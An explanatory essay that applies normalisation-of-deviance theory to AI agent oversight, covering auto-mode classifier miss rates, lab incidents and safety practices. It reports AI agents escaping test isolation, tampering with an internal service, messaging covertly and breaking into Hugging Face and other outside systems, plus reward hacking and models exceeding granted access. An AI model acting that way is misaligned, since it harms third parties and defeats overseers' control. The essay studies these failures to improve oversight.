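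The standing rules failed because they sent most decisions back to the participants, who then approved most of the overreach. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a reviewer's attention is limited, so a system that requires more approvals can be less safe. Suppose one system sends a reviewer ten prompts a day, covering 80% of the dangerous actions, and the reviewer catches half of those, or 40% of the total. Another system sends 200 prompts a day, covering every dangerous action, but the reviewer starts skimming and catches only 10%. These figures are invented, but the testers' performance fell after 50 prompts, which makes the pattern plausible.

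### How the classifier decides, and what it misses

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the replacement works. The agent can read files and edit those inside the user's project without review. A classifier, an AI model that decides which actions to allow or block, checks nearly everything else. Its fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first flagged. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to win approval.

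How many dangerous actions it misses depends greatly on who tests it and what they test it with. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples during a two-week pilot that Anthropic arranged. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites outside testing that produced much worse results.

| What the classifier had to catch | Share missed |
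|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data elsewhere | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks | 12%, then 7% after Anthropic's changes |
| 1,053 dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 11% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what Anthropic's staff had authorised | 17% |
| Outside testing cited in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning* | Up to 81% |

The 17% comes from the most realistic of Anthropic's tests, but that test had only 52 cases, so the true figure could be from about 9% to 30%. The outside testers also found that 36.8% of actions never reached the classifier. Some of these may have been edits inside the project. Yan cites a benchmark of deliberately ambiguous requests in which automated permission systems also missed some cases where an agent exceeded its authority.

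In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Sometimes the classifier relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. NASA's reviewers made a similar mistake when they treated damage they had accepted on one flight as a precedent for the next.

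Anthropic also reports that in tests by the firm Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% of these attacks succeeded against its latest models with permission checks bypassed, so there were almost no otherwise successful attacks for the classifier to stop. The 720 attempts were 72 scenarios, each run ten times. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 0.4% if all the attempts are independent, and about 4% if only the scenarios are.

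### Does the classifier restore the safeguard?

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) states that from version 2.1.283 auto mode is the default on every plan in a terminal or the VS Code editor. On 22 October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow within a week on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and that administrators of large organisations would get an email before the change reached them. Users can still choose manual approval. Anthropic announced the change and published its reasons, so this was an open decision rather than drift.

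Even an imperfect classifier is a clear improvement for the many users who had already bypassed every check, but Anthropic's engineers accepted that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who reads each command carefully. They also wrote that it should not replace careful human review where mistakes would have serious consequences, and Anthropic repeated that advice in August for high-stakes changes to live systems. But a developer who follows it has to notice when a task is an exception and start checking again after weeks of not having to.

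The classifier does not get tired, which removes one cause of the human failures. But people still have to notice when the classifier itself fails, which is Bainbridge's question about the alarm. When it wrongly lets an action through, the user sees nothing unless the damage becomes obvious later. The blocks that users do see can also be misleading. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, had at least one blocked action in about 10% of sessions, which Anthropic takes as evidence that the classifier is useful. But in Anthropic's tests, it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session of about 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

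Claude Code also still relies on the user as a last resort, and returns to asking for manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The user must then judge individual commands while something unusual is happening, with little recent practice and perhaps no idea what the agent has been doing for the past hour. Bainbridge described the same difficulty for plant operators who suddenly have to take the controls.

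People may also offset some of the extra safety by taking more risks, as Rasmussen expected of drivers with anti-lock brakes. In the experiment, the testers let through 910 dangerous commands and auto mode let through 116. Auto mode's advantage would disappear if people gave agents enough extra freedom to produce nearly eight times as many dangerous commands. There is no evidence of an increase that large, but Anthropic promotes auto mode partly because it lets agents work unattended for longer, and one customer runs them overnight.

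On present evidence, the classifier is probably a better safeguard than the average user clicking through prompts, but developers who once trusted the agent too much can now trust the classifier too much, and so can the managers who decide how much the agents may do. The classifier is easier to monitor in one respect, because Anthropic can keep testing it with known dangerous commands, which it cannot do with every developer. But its mistakes can also spread further, because a blind spot affects every session that relies on the classifier until someone finds it, whereas a careless developer usually endangers one project.

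## Warning signs and policy changes at AI developers

The companies that build AI agents also have to supervise them in training and in tests before release. Some critics think these companies are normalising deviance. The security researcher Johann Rehberger argued in a December 2025 essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, that companies mistake the absence of successful attacks on their AI products for security.

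A clean record is even weaker evidence of safety from attackers than of safety from accidents. Attackers deliberately look for the weakest product, but they may not attack it until enough people use it to make an attack worthwhile. A company can also have a clean record because it failed to notice an attack.

### Four mechanisms, and a standard that may not exist

Barkett and colleagues made a fuller case in September 2026, in what they believe is the first sustained attempt to apply Vaughan's theory to the companies building the most advanced AI. They describe four mechanisms that preceded earlier disasters and that they also see at these companies:

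- **Production pressure.** A handful of companies compete for customers while the United States and China compete for strategic advantage. People who argue for caution have to win the argument against speed, as Thiokol's engineers had to on the night before the Challenger launch.
- **False assurance from success.** A model passes its tests, the company releases it and nothing terrible happens. The company takes this as evidence that both the model and the tests are good, which makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next model.
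- **Structural secrecy.** Safety teams, product teams and senior managers have different information and different incentives. Staff who look for a model's weaknesses may record what they find without having the authority to delay its release.
- **Weakened independent oversight.** Developers write their own safety policies, carry them out and enforce them. Barkett and colleagues compare this to the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, when Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the FAA was supposed to oversee.

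Barkett and colleagues conclude that a developer can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure. NASA's experience with four levels of formal review shows that this can happen, but the argument about AI rests mostly on its resemblance to such cases, and they accept that "consistency is not proof". Safety researchers have resigned and companies have rewritten their safety policies, as one would expect if standards were slipping, but both could also happen at companies that were learning under difficult conditions.

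AI developers also know much more about this kind of danger than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness does not prevent drift if the organisation stays the same, though they admit this is hard to check.

Their account does not fit Vaughan's definition well in one respect. They point out that a new technology has no mature standards, so whatever companies already do becomes the standard. If so, there may be no earlier standard to depart from, and a developer could run dangerous tests without having relaxed any standard.

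### Telling learning from normalisation

Barkett and colleagues propose testing whether a company's policy revisions follow new safety information or competitors' moves. The test also covers how the wording changes. If the company is learning, they expect the thresholds that trigger extra safeguards to become stricter or more precise. If it is normalising deviance, they expect the wording to become more permissive, and clauses that let the company adjust to its competitors to become harder to remove.

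Judging a policy change requires checking separately why the company made it and whether it tightened or loosened a rule. A company that tightens a rule after an incident is probably learning. Loosening a rule because a competitor has none is probably not a sign of learning. Loosening one after new research is harder to judge, as when NASA kept raising its limit on acceptable O-ring damage.

Some events are also hard to classify. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's systems. For Anthropic, this was both a competitor's announcement and important safety information.

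There may also be too few revisions for the test to give a clear answer. Suppose a company has revised its policy five times, and each revision was equally likely to follow a competitor's move or new safety information. By chance, at least four of the five would follow competitors' moves about 19% of the time. All five would do so about 3% of the time, so only five out of five would be reasonably strong evidence.

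Barkett and colleagues also suggest comparing the accounts of people who left AI developers between 2024 and 2026, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, which could show what insiders knew and when. Several described standards eroding as releases passed without visible harm. But people who resign over safety are more likely to describe erosion than colleagues who stay, so using only their accounts would bias the evidence, as studying only accidents does.

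### OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could carry out cyberattacks, so it had deliberately switched off some of the safeguards that protect its released products. Isolating the test environment from the internet was supposed to make this safe. The evidence for or against drift is how staff responded when the isolation began to fail. The table summarises the sequence of events given in OpenAI's technical report.

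| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using forbidden internet access and an improvised message board | Leaders responsible for incidents still did not grasp the significance of the messages in early July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
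| 5 July | Another alert followed the failure of an internal service, and responders found that agents had tampered with it | Took the service offline and blocked the routes they knew about |
| 7 July | No new alert reported | Resumed cybersecurity evaluations |
| 19–20 July | A further alert led to evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | Stopped the evaluations and told Hugging Face |

The agents were back on the internet on 8 July, a day after the restart, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only to ask, as a customer, whether its own data was safe.

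OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, and wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, that they "should" have. Axios reported more bluntly in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

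The decision of 27 June is the strongest evidence of drift. Responders had already found that the agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, yet on-call staff thought the evaluation could continue. The restart on 7 July also resembles NASA's handling of foam strikes, which NASA treated as damage to repair between flights. OpenAI's staff closed the routes they had found but did not yet understand why the agents kept looking for ways out.

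There is weaker evidence that staff had come to accept such behaviour because earlier episodes had ended well. OpenAI does not give the on-call staff's reasons, and nothing it has published shows anyone raising a limit on what agents were allowed to do. Turner's idea of accident incubation fits better, because one team had part of the evidence in May and the on-call staff had more in June, but the leaders who handled the July alert did not see how it was connected. This is also a clear example of structural secrecy, since OpenAI does not describe anyone hiding the information.

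These tests also lacked a useful safeguard that OpenAI already had, monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI used them on many of its main training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. OpenAI describes the missing monitors as a gap in coverage and does not suggest that anyone had removed them.

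OpenAI's response supports the view that it was learning. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It later paused part of the training of models intended for release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold at the end of August. It also now requires staff to pause the activity after the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff had let the activity continue after such an alert.

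Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and published their findings on the same day as OpenAI. METR is a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models and their risks. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) also pointed to information OpenAI had not disclosed. A list of earlier alerts would be the most useful missing evidence. If on-call staff had dismissed several similar alerts because each proved harmless, their handling of the June alert would look much more like normalisation of deviance. They may simply have misjudged the June alert if it was the first of its kind.

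### Anthropic's undetected break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, the earliest from April, in which its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an environment run by Irregular, a company that builds such tests, was connected to the internet by mistake, and neither company knew. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

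The search had missed some records. While collecting material for METR in August, Anthropic found more runs with internet access and a fourth incident, from January. This was the earliest known break-in, and it had gone unnoticed for about seven months. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

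Anthropic's accounts mostly describe checks that were never in place, rather than checks that staff had relaxed. Nobody had properly verified that the test environments were sealed. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits to "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment.

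Random sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. The first search found six such runs, about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had checked a random 1% of the transcripts, it would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six; with a 10% sample, the chance would have been about 47%. The reviewer would still have had to recognise what the transcript showed. A sample that missed all six could easily have given false reassurance while the break-ins continued.

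The tests were supposed to have no internet access, but the people responsible did not know that anyone had breached this standard, so this was not normalisation of deviance. It is a better example of accident incubation, and perhaps of what Turner called a decoy. In April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to improve its security and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It later acknowledged that this effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

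### The missing filters and the dismissed warnings

Anthropic found another gap in the filters meant to stop dangerous uses of its models. The filters had been missing from platforms used by its contractors, and the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the gap lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it. Anthropic then corrected its rating of the risk that its models would help someone make known types of chemical or biological weapon. The new rating was higher, though still no more than "low".

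The missing filters also do not meet the second condition for normalisation of deviance, because nobody had knowingly accepted their absence. A missing filter blocks nothing, so its log is empty, which can look like an absence of dangerous requests. The original rating shows false assurance, since it relied on a safeguard that nobody had confirmed was working. But the correction is evidence of learning, because Anthropic published a less favourable judgement about a period that was already over. Investigators would need to know whether the filters had ever run on those platforms, and whose job it was to check, to tell a lapse from an omission.

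Anthropic's training system provides better evidence of drift. The company trains models on automatically scored practice tasks. By the spring of 2026 it was producing tasks faster than it could check them, and flawed ones were getting through. Some could be solved only by cheating, so a model trained on them could learn to cheat. Automated monitors flagged suspicious tasks for people to judge, but reviewers dismissed some of these warnings as false alarms, and those flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

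Here the reviewers had a standard, knew of a possible breach and judged it acceptable, while production pressure left less time for checking. Evidence about why they dismissed the warnings is missing. If most earlier warnings had been false, some distrust was reasonable. To show normalisation, Anthropic would have to find that reviewers became more willing to dismiss real problems as more such problems passed without visible harm.

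Anthropic also intervened before it knew about any of the break-ins. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month, rebuilt the system and required new checks. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks and put them back only after fixing them. Anthropic noticed the strain on its checks and acted on it, whereas Starbuck and Milliken expected organisations to keep trimming their safeguards until a serious failure. The later dismissals show that the repair was incomplete.

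### Known faults that became more serious

Both companies had also seen milder forms of the behaviour behind these incidents. A model is "reward hacking" when it earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, for example by finding the answers online. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face largely to find solutions to their test. OpenAI said reward hacking was a long-standing problem that affects all of today's most advanced language models, and that it had fixed the vast majority of the cases it had observed.

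OpenAI reviewed the training of the model mainly responsible and found that more complex cheating had become more common as training went on. Some of this cheating had earned rewards, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* also reports. Anthropic had likewise reported milder versions of its models' misconduct in system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. It described the break-ins as more severe cases of known problems rather than a new kind.

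This resembles the history of the O-rings more closely than the network failures do. Engineers knew of a fault, recorded it openly and continued to release models that had it, and later the fault caused something worse. But Anthropic was not simply accepting the behaviour. In February, it discarded three days of training on one model after noticing signs of reward hacking. It is also unclear whether either company had a limit on how much of this behaviour it would tolerate, and without one, outsiders cannot tell whether its tolerance changed.

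Newer models have shown the fault less often in tests. When Anthropic recreated part of one incident in a simulation, the model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models did so in about 30%. In later tests reported in Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, the newest models used access they had not been given in no more than 1.6% of cases, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5. The newest models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, so the improvement may be smaller in real use.

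Anthropic also changed its explanation of the break-ins. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which it thought had mistaken real systems for part of the simulation. In September, after further tests, it withdrew part of this account. It concluded that the models had tended to dismiss good evidence that the systems were real, and that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements. An organisation that was normalising the problem would probably not publish a harsher explanation six weeks after a milder one.

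### Dropping a pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out how the company will manage the dangers of more capable models. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports, including the August report that disclosed the missing filters.

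Critics call this change erosion, and it did weaken the standard. But it was an open decision in a published document, and it does not meet two of the conditions for normalisation of deviance. It did not depend on earlier breaches having ended well, and it happened in a single step rather than a series.

Under the test proposed by Barkett and colleagues, however, the change would count as normalisation, because a clause that depends on how far ahead a competitor is clearly responds to competition rather than to new evidence about the hazard. The test therefore detects any weakening of standards under competitive pressure, even when it is deliberate and public. That is worth measuring, but it is broader than what Vaughan described at NASA, where nobody had announced a lower standard.

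A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful company stops and its competitors continue, the most advanced models will still arrive, perhaps from less careful companies. In its August statement on safety, Anthropic distinguished between slowing its own work when safety required it and slowing the whole industry, which it thought would need coordination between companies and governments.

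The argument against the new policy is that a competitor's progress does not make Anthropic's own models safer. The company could now continue despite a danger it had previously considered serious enough to justify stopping. If every developer adopted the same rule, each could cite the others as its reason for continuing, and all could accept more risk than any would have chosen alone.

Anthropic's later conduct provides some evidence for both sides. After dropping the pledge, it still paused some work, including its cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. But Anthropic chose these pauses itself, and they were limited. The old pledge would have mattered most when stopping was expensive and the company did not want to. The next revision may be more informative, because if Anthropic uses version 3.0 as the baseline for a further relaxation, the changes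 will begin to look like drift rather than a single open decision.

### Amazon's outages

Amazon is a useful comparison because its problems arose from using AI in ordinary software work. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages. An internal note listed changes made with the help of generative AI among the contributing factors and described safeguards for some of these new uses as not yet fully established. Amazon disputed how large a part AI had played.

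If the note was right, engineers had few AI-specific standards to deviate from. They may have moved too fast, but that differs from gradually relaxing a safeguard. Amazon would still have had ordinary rules for testing and approving software, including AI-written code. If engineers skipped those rules for AI-assisted changes because earlier ones had worked, that would be normalisation of deviance, but the reported facts do not show whether they did.

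The meeting is modest evidence of learning, since the company was looking for a pattern across several failures. The greater danger may come later, if Amazon bases its first standards on whatever its engineers were already doing. Common shortcuts could then become part of the rules, and nobody would see them as departures.

### How much outside reviewers could see

Outside reviews make it harder for a developer to judge only by its own past practice. Anthropic has given METR increasing access but has kept some control over what METR publishes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

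METR's next review covered how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week investigation, which found that scores on an index of the models' capabilities had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Faster research leaves less time to find faults in each new model, and a system's earlier safety record becomes less relevant when the system changes this quickly.

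In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. An early warning is supposed to come while the danger is still low, so both judgements could be right.

Readers cannot fully check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help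 other companies go faster, which would increase the risk.

That is a plausible reason, and METR could at least disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it. This arrangement is stronger than the one used to certify the 737 MAX, because METR's own staff did the analysis. But METR needed Anthropic's permission to see and publish the evidence, so the company had more control than an independent regulator would normally allow.

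Within days of METR's report, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 without declaring that it had crossed the automated research threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected that METR's findings did not justify confidence that the model was below the threshold. METR's estimate included a more capable internal model, but Mowshowitz thought the two models were close enough for the result to matter. He also complained that test scores rise a little with each model and Anthropic then decides whether a threshold has been crossed. For biological risks, he wanted the company to specify what score would have changed its decision.

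This could allow the baseline to shift, because each new model looks only slightly more capable than the last one the company judged acceptable. One disputed decision does not show that the baseline has shifted. Better evidence would be a numerical threshold that Anthropic set in advance and then raised when a model reached it.

METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four break-ins separately. The agreement allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information and gives METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents. METR may therefore be able to find out whether anyone saw earlier signs of the problem and decided they were acceptable.

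## Practices that keep safeguards in place

Organisations can try to stop safeguards from eroding by encouraging everyone to take safety seriously, or by adopting specific rules that block one of the five premises behind drift. Encouragement is better known, but rules are easier to check because an outsider can find out whether they exist and whether people follow them.

### Safety culture

Safety culture is the shared priorities and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives safety in daily work. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in 1986, in its report on the Chernobyl accident. The group's *Safety Culture* (IAEA, 1991) defined it as the characteristics and attitudes that make nuclear safety an overriding priority, so that safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance".

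The group also demanded that safety override production schedules if necessary, and that there be enough experienced staff to do safety work without rushing. It wanted large organisations to have an independent internal unit that scrutinises safety and reports to senior managers. The group expected every organisation to say it already did all this, so it added a long list of questions for self-examination. It warned that good procedures are not enough if people follow them mechanically.

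Researchers usually measure safety culture by asking workers how seriously their managers take safety, and call the result the safety climate. Jeremy Beus and colleagues (2010) found in a meta-analysis of such studies that workplaces with a better safety climate had fewer injuries, and that workers' belief in their managers' commitment to safety was the most reliable predictor. But past injuries predicted the climate better than the climate predicted later injuries. The link may therefore exist partly because people who have seen colleagues get hurt think less of their managers.

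Injury rates are also a weak guide to the risk of catastrophe, because injuries and catastrophes often have different causes. A campaign about gloves and handrails will reduce injuries but won't fix a corroded pressure valve. In 2004, BP's refinery in Texas City had the lowest injury rate in its history. In March 2005, an explosion there killed 15 people. A panel chaired by former US Secretary of State James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken its falling injury rate for evidence that it was controlling the risk of major accidents at its refineries.

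### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers at Berkeley began studying organisations that run hazardous technology for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than expected. They called these high-reliability organisations, and their main examples were US Navy aircraft carriers and American air traffic control. Carriers were surprising because their crews were young, soon moved on to other jobs, and had to launch and land aircraft on a crowded deck. The researchers found that crews followed a strict hierarchy in quiet periods, but when flying was busy, whoever knew most about a problem made the decisions.

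Karl Weick and his colleague Kathleen Sutcliffe later drew five principles from this research. Each is easier to understand through a practice:

- Preoccupation with failure. When a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the deck, aircraft already in the air had to land ashore until the crew found it. The next day, officers commended him in a ceremony.
- Reluctance to simplify. People from different specialisms examine a fault before anyone settles on an explanation.
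- Sensitivity to operations. As traffic builds up, air traffic controllers stand behind a busy colleague and help watch for conflicts.
- Commitment to resilience. Crews rehearse fires and equipment failures so that they can limit the harm when something does go wrong.
- Deference to expertise. Even the most junior sailor on the flight deck can stop a landing on seeing a danger.

The practices are sensible, but the Berkeley group chose its organisations for their good records, which is again selection on the outcome, this time with successes. If careless organisations also hold drills and let junior staff speak up, those habits cannot explain the good records. Aircraft carriers also have no commercial rivals, and in peacetime they can usually stop flying when something looks wrong. The 2025 collision over the Potomac is a difficult case for the theory, because air traffic control was one of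 the systems it was based on.

### Sagan and Perrow

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the theory on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a series of near misses, several of them caused by safeguards. He had expected the theory to do well there, because the military had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident.

On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead set off the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

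The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland as a backup. If the base went silent, the crew could check whether it had been attacked. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles away with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the base, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber together, which would have looked very much like an attack.

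Sagan also doubted that organisations learn from such events. Commanders had reasons to hide them, blame someone junior or present them as proof that the system worked.

He concluded that Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" fitted better. In his 1984 book of that name, Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems where parts interact in ways operators cannot foresee and each failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Extra safeguards add more parts that can interact, and managers may use the apparent safety to run the system faster. Perrow thought society should redesign the most dangerous of these systems or give them up.

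La Porte and Rochlin replied that they had never claimed that good organisation could prevent every accident, and had only described how some organisations achieved better results than anyone expected. Defenders who argue that none of Sagan's near misses led to a nuclear explosion, so other safeguards must have worked, make the same mistake as Dillon and Tinsley's volunteers, who took an escape as proof of resilience. Forty years without an accidental nuclear war would be compatible with a risk as high as 7% a year.

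Perrow's theory is also hard to test. An "inevitable" accident might happen once in ten years or once in ten thousand, and he gave no way to calculate which. Many disasters had simpler causes, and Perrow himself counted the loss of Challenger among them. His most useful advice is to slow a dangerous process down or remove the hazard, because either can achieve more than another layer of protection.

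### Waivers that expire

A waiver is formal permission to depart from a safety standard. If it has an end date, the standard applies again after that date unless someone argues for an extension. This keeps the relaxed practice from becoming the new baseline (premise 4).

American rules let an airliner fly with certain equipment broken, but airlines must repair most items within 3, 10 or 120 days. NASA's waivers of safety requirements, by contrast, could last indefinitely. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted 3,233 waivers for Shuttle components whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and NASA had left more than a third of them unreviewed for ten years.

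Exceptions to safeguards accumulate unless they have end dates. A team that grants two a week will have 104 in force after a year if none expire, but only about nine if each expires after 30 days. In Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, researchers from the University of Oxford and the non-profit SaferAI warn that permission exceptions for AI agents pile up in the same way at AI developers, through decisions that each seem sensible.

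An end date on a waiver does not help if renewal is automatic. Lawrence Mulloy waived the O-ring launch constraint separately for each flight, so each waiver effectively expired at landing, and he issued another for the next flight. Whoever renews a waiver has to compare the current practice with the original standard, and preferably someone who did not approve the last waiver should sign the new one. The case for expiry rests on examples like this, not on controlled comparisons.

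### Proof of safety, not proof of danger

Safety evidence is often inconclusive, so it matters whether a team requires proof of safety to proceed or proof of danger to stop. Suppose engineers raise ten doubts a year and tests can settle only four of them. The other six will stop work if the team requires proof of safety, but it will proceed despite them if it requires proof of danger. Requiring proof of safety means that a run of good outcomes is no longer enough to justify proceeding by default.

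On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers had to prove that launching was unsafe, which Barkett and colleagues attribute to years of schedule pressure. The Columbia Board found that in 2003, engineers worried about the foam strike also had to prove that the Shuttle was unsafe before managers would seek pictures of the wing.

In August 2024 NASA decided to send Boeing's Starliner capsule home from the International Space Station without its two astronauts, who stayed on the station for months longer. Thrusters had failed on the way there, and engineers could not agree that they would work on the way back. The capsule landed safely, so the caution was very disruptive and had no visible benefit, but this does not make the decision a mistake.

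Testing cannot show very high reliability, so organisations cannot demand complete proof. They have to write down in advance how much evidence is enough. Otherwise the people under pressure to proceed will set that standard when they make the decision.

### Measuring the margin that is left

Measuring a system's safety margin shows how close it is to failing, whereas counting accidents shows only whether it has already failed. Measuring the margin also counters premise 2 by giving people better evidence than their clean record. It tests premise 5 directly, because a shrinking margin means the hazard has not shrunk to match the relaxed practice.

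After the Texas City explosion, the oil industry adopted indicators such as how often a plant exceeds its safe operating limits or triggers an emergency device. These events are common enough to count every month. They are also more closely related to the causes of explosions than minor injuries such as twisted ankles are, though this claim rests on engineering reasoning, not on a measured effect on the number of explosions.

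The crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 shows that a good indicator is not enough. Mechanics could measure wear on the screw in the aircraft's tail by how much it moved, and the limit was 0.040 inch (1 mm). In September 1997 they measured exactly 0.040 inch, repeated the check, got 0.033 and returned the aircraft to service. Nobody measured the screw again in the 28 months before the crash. Margins need to be measured often enough to detect change, and a reading at the limit should lead to a repair rather than a repeat measurement.

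AI developers are looking for a comparable measure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluating "monitorability", or how reliably a monitor can detect misconduct from a model's reasoning and actions. A decline in monitorability would be a warning even if the monitors had missed nothing so far. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also suggested basing shared limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity reflects a model's ability more than the strength of its safeguards, so it could not measure the margin between the two on its own.

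### Confidential reports of near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, set up in 1976, was meant to keep past success from eroding safeguards. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's staff remove the names and warn the industry about hazards. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA, provided there was no accident or crime. The system has collected more than two million reports. They add hazards and mistakes to a record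 that would otherwise contain only safe landings, which keeps that record from being taken as proof of safety.

The number of reports is not a measure of how common a hazard is, since it may rise because the danger has grown or because people have become more honest about reporting it. An absence of reports is equally ambiguous. The US Army's near-miss database contained no reports from the area around Reagan National Airport before the 2025 collision.

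In data on American airlines from 1990 to 2007, Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2016) found some evidence that airlines improved after accidents and after near misses with an obvious danger, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning. This agrees with Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, but the analysis used past events to predict later ones, so it could share some of the statistical problems of the rocket-launch study. A reporting system seems to need someone who can explain why an apparently harmless event was dangerous.

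### Planted test faults

A safeguard that rarely has to act can stop working without anyone noticing. Planting faults on purpose prevents this, because a weakened safeguard then fails visibly while nothing is at stake.

Airport baggage scanners use threat image projection, in which the computer occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener it was a test. Suppose one bag in 100,000 contains a weapon. A screener who checks 1,000 bags a week would see one about every two years. If the computer plants an image in one bag in a hundred, a supervisor gets ten results a week. After ten weeks without a miss, the rule of three puts the screener's miss rate for planted images below about 3%.

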